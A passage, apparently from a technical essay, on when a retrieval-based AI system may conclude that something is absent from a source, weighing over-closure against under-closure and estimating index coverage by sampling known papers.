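The search must also cover the entire source. If the retriever passes only 20 titles to the model, attaching the index's declaration of completeness to them would make over-closure more likely. An exact search of every title for "calibrated retrieval" would justify a "no" if it found nothing. To rule out papers about the same idea in different words, the system would have to judge every title, and a single mistake could make it miss a match.

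For many sources, nobody can declare whether they are complete. The system can then treat missing facts as unknown, which prevents over-closure but causes under-closure whenever the source is complete. It could also estimate coverage by checking the index for 50 papers known from elsewhere. If five were missing, the index would be incomplete. Finding all 50 would not prove it complete, since a random sample of that size could miss a gap of up to about 6%, and papers that are easy to find elsewhere may also be more likely to appear in the index. Such an estimate could set the size of a soft penalty, but it would not justify an unqualified "no". The system could instead report that no title in the index matched and that all 50 papers it checked were there.
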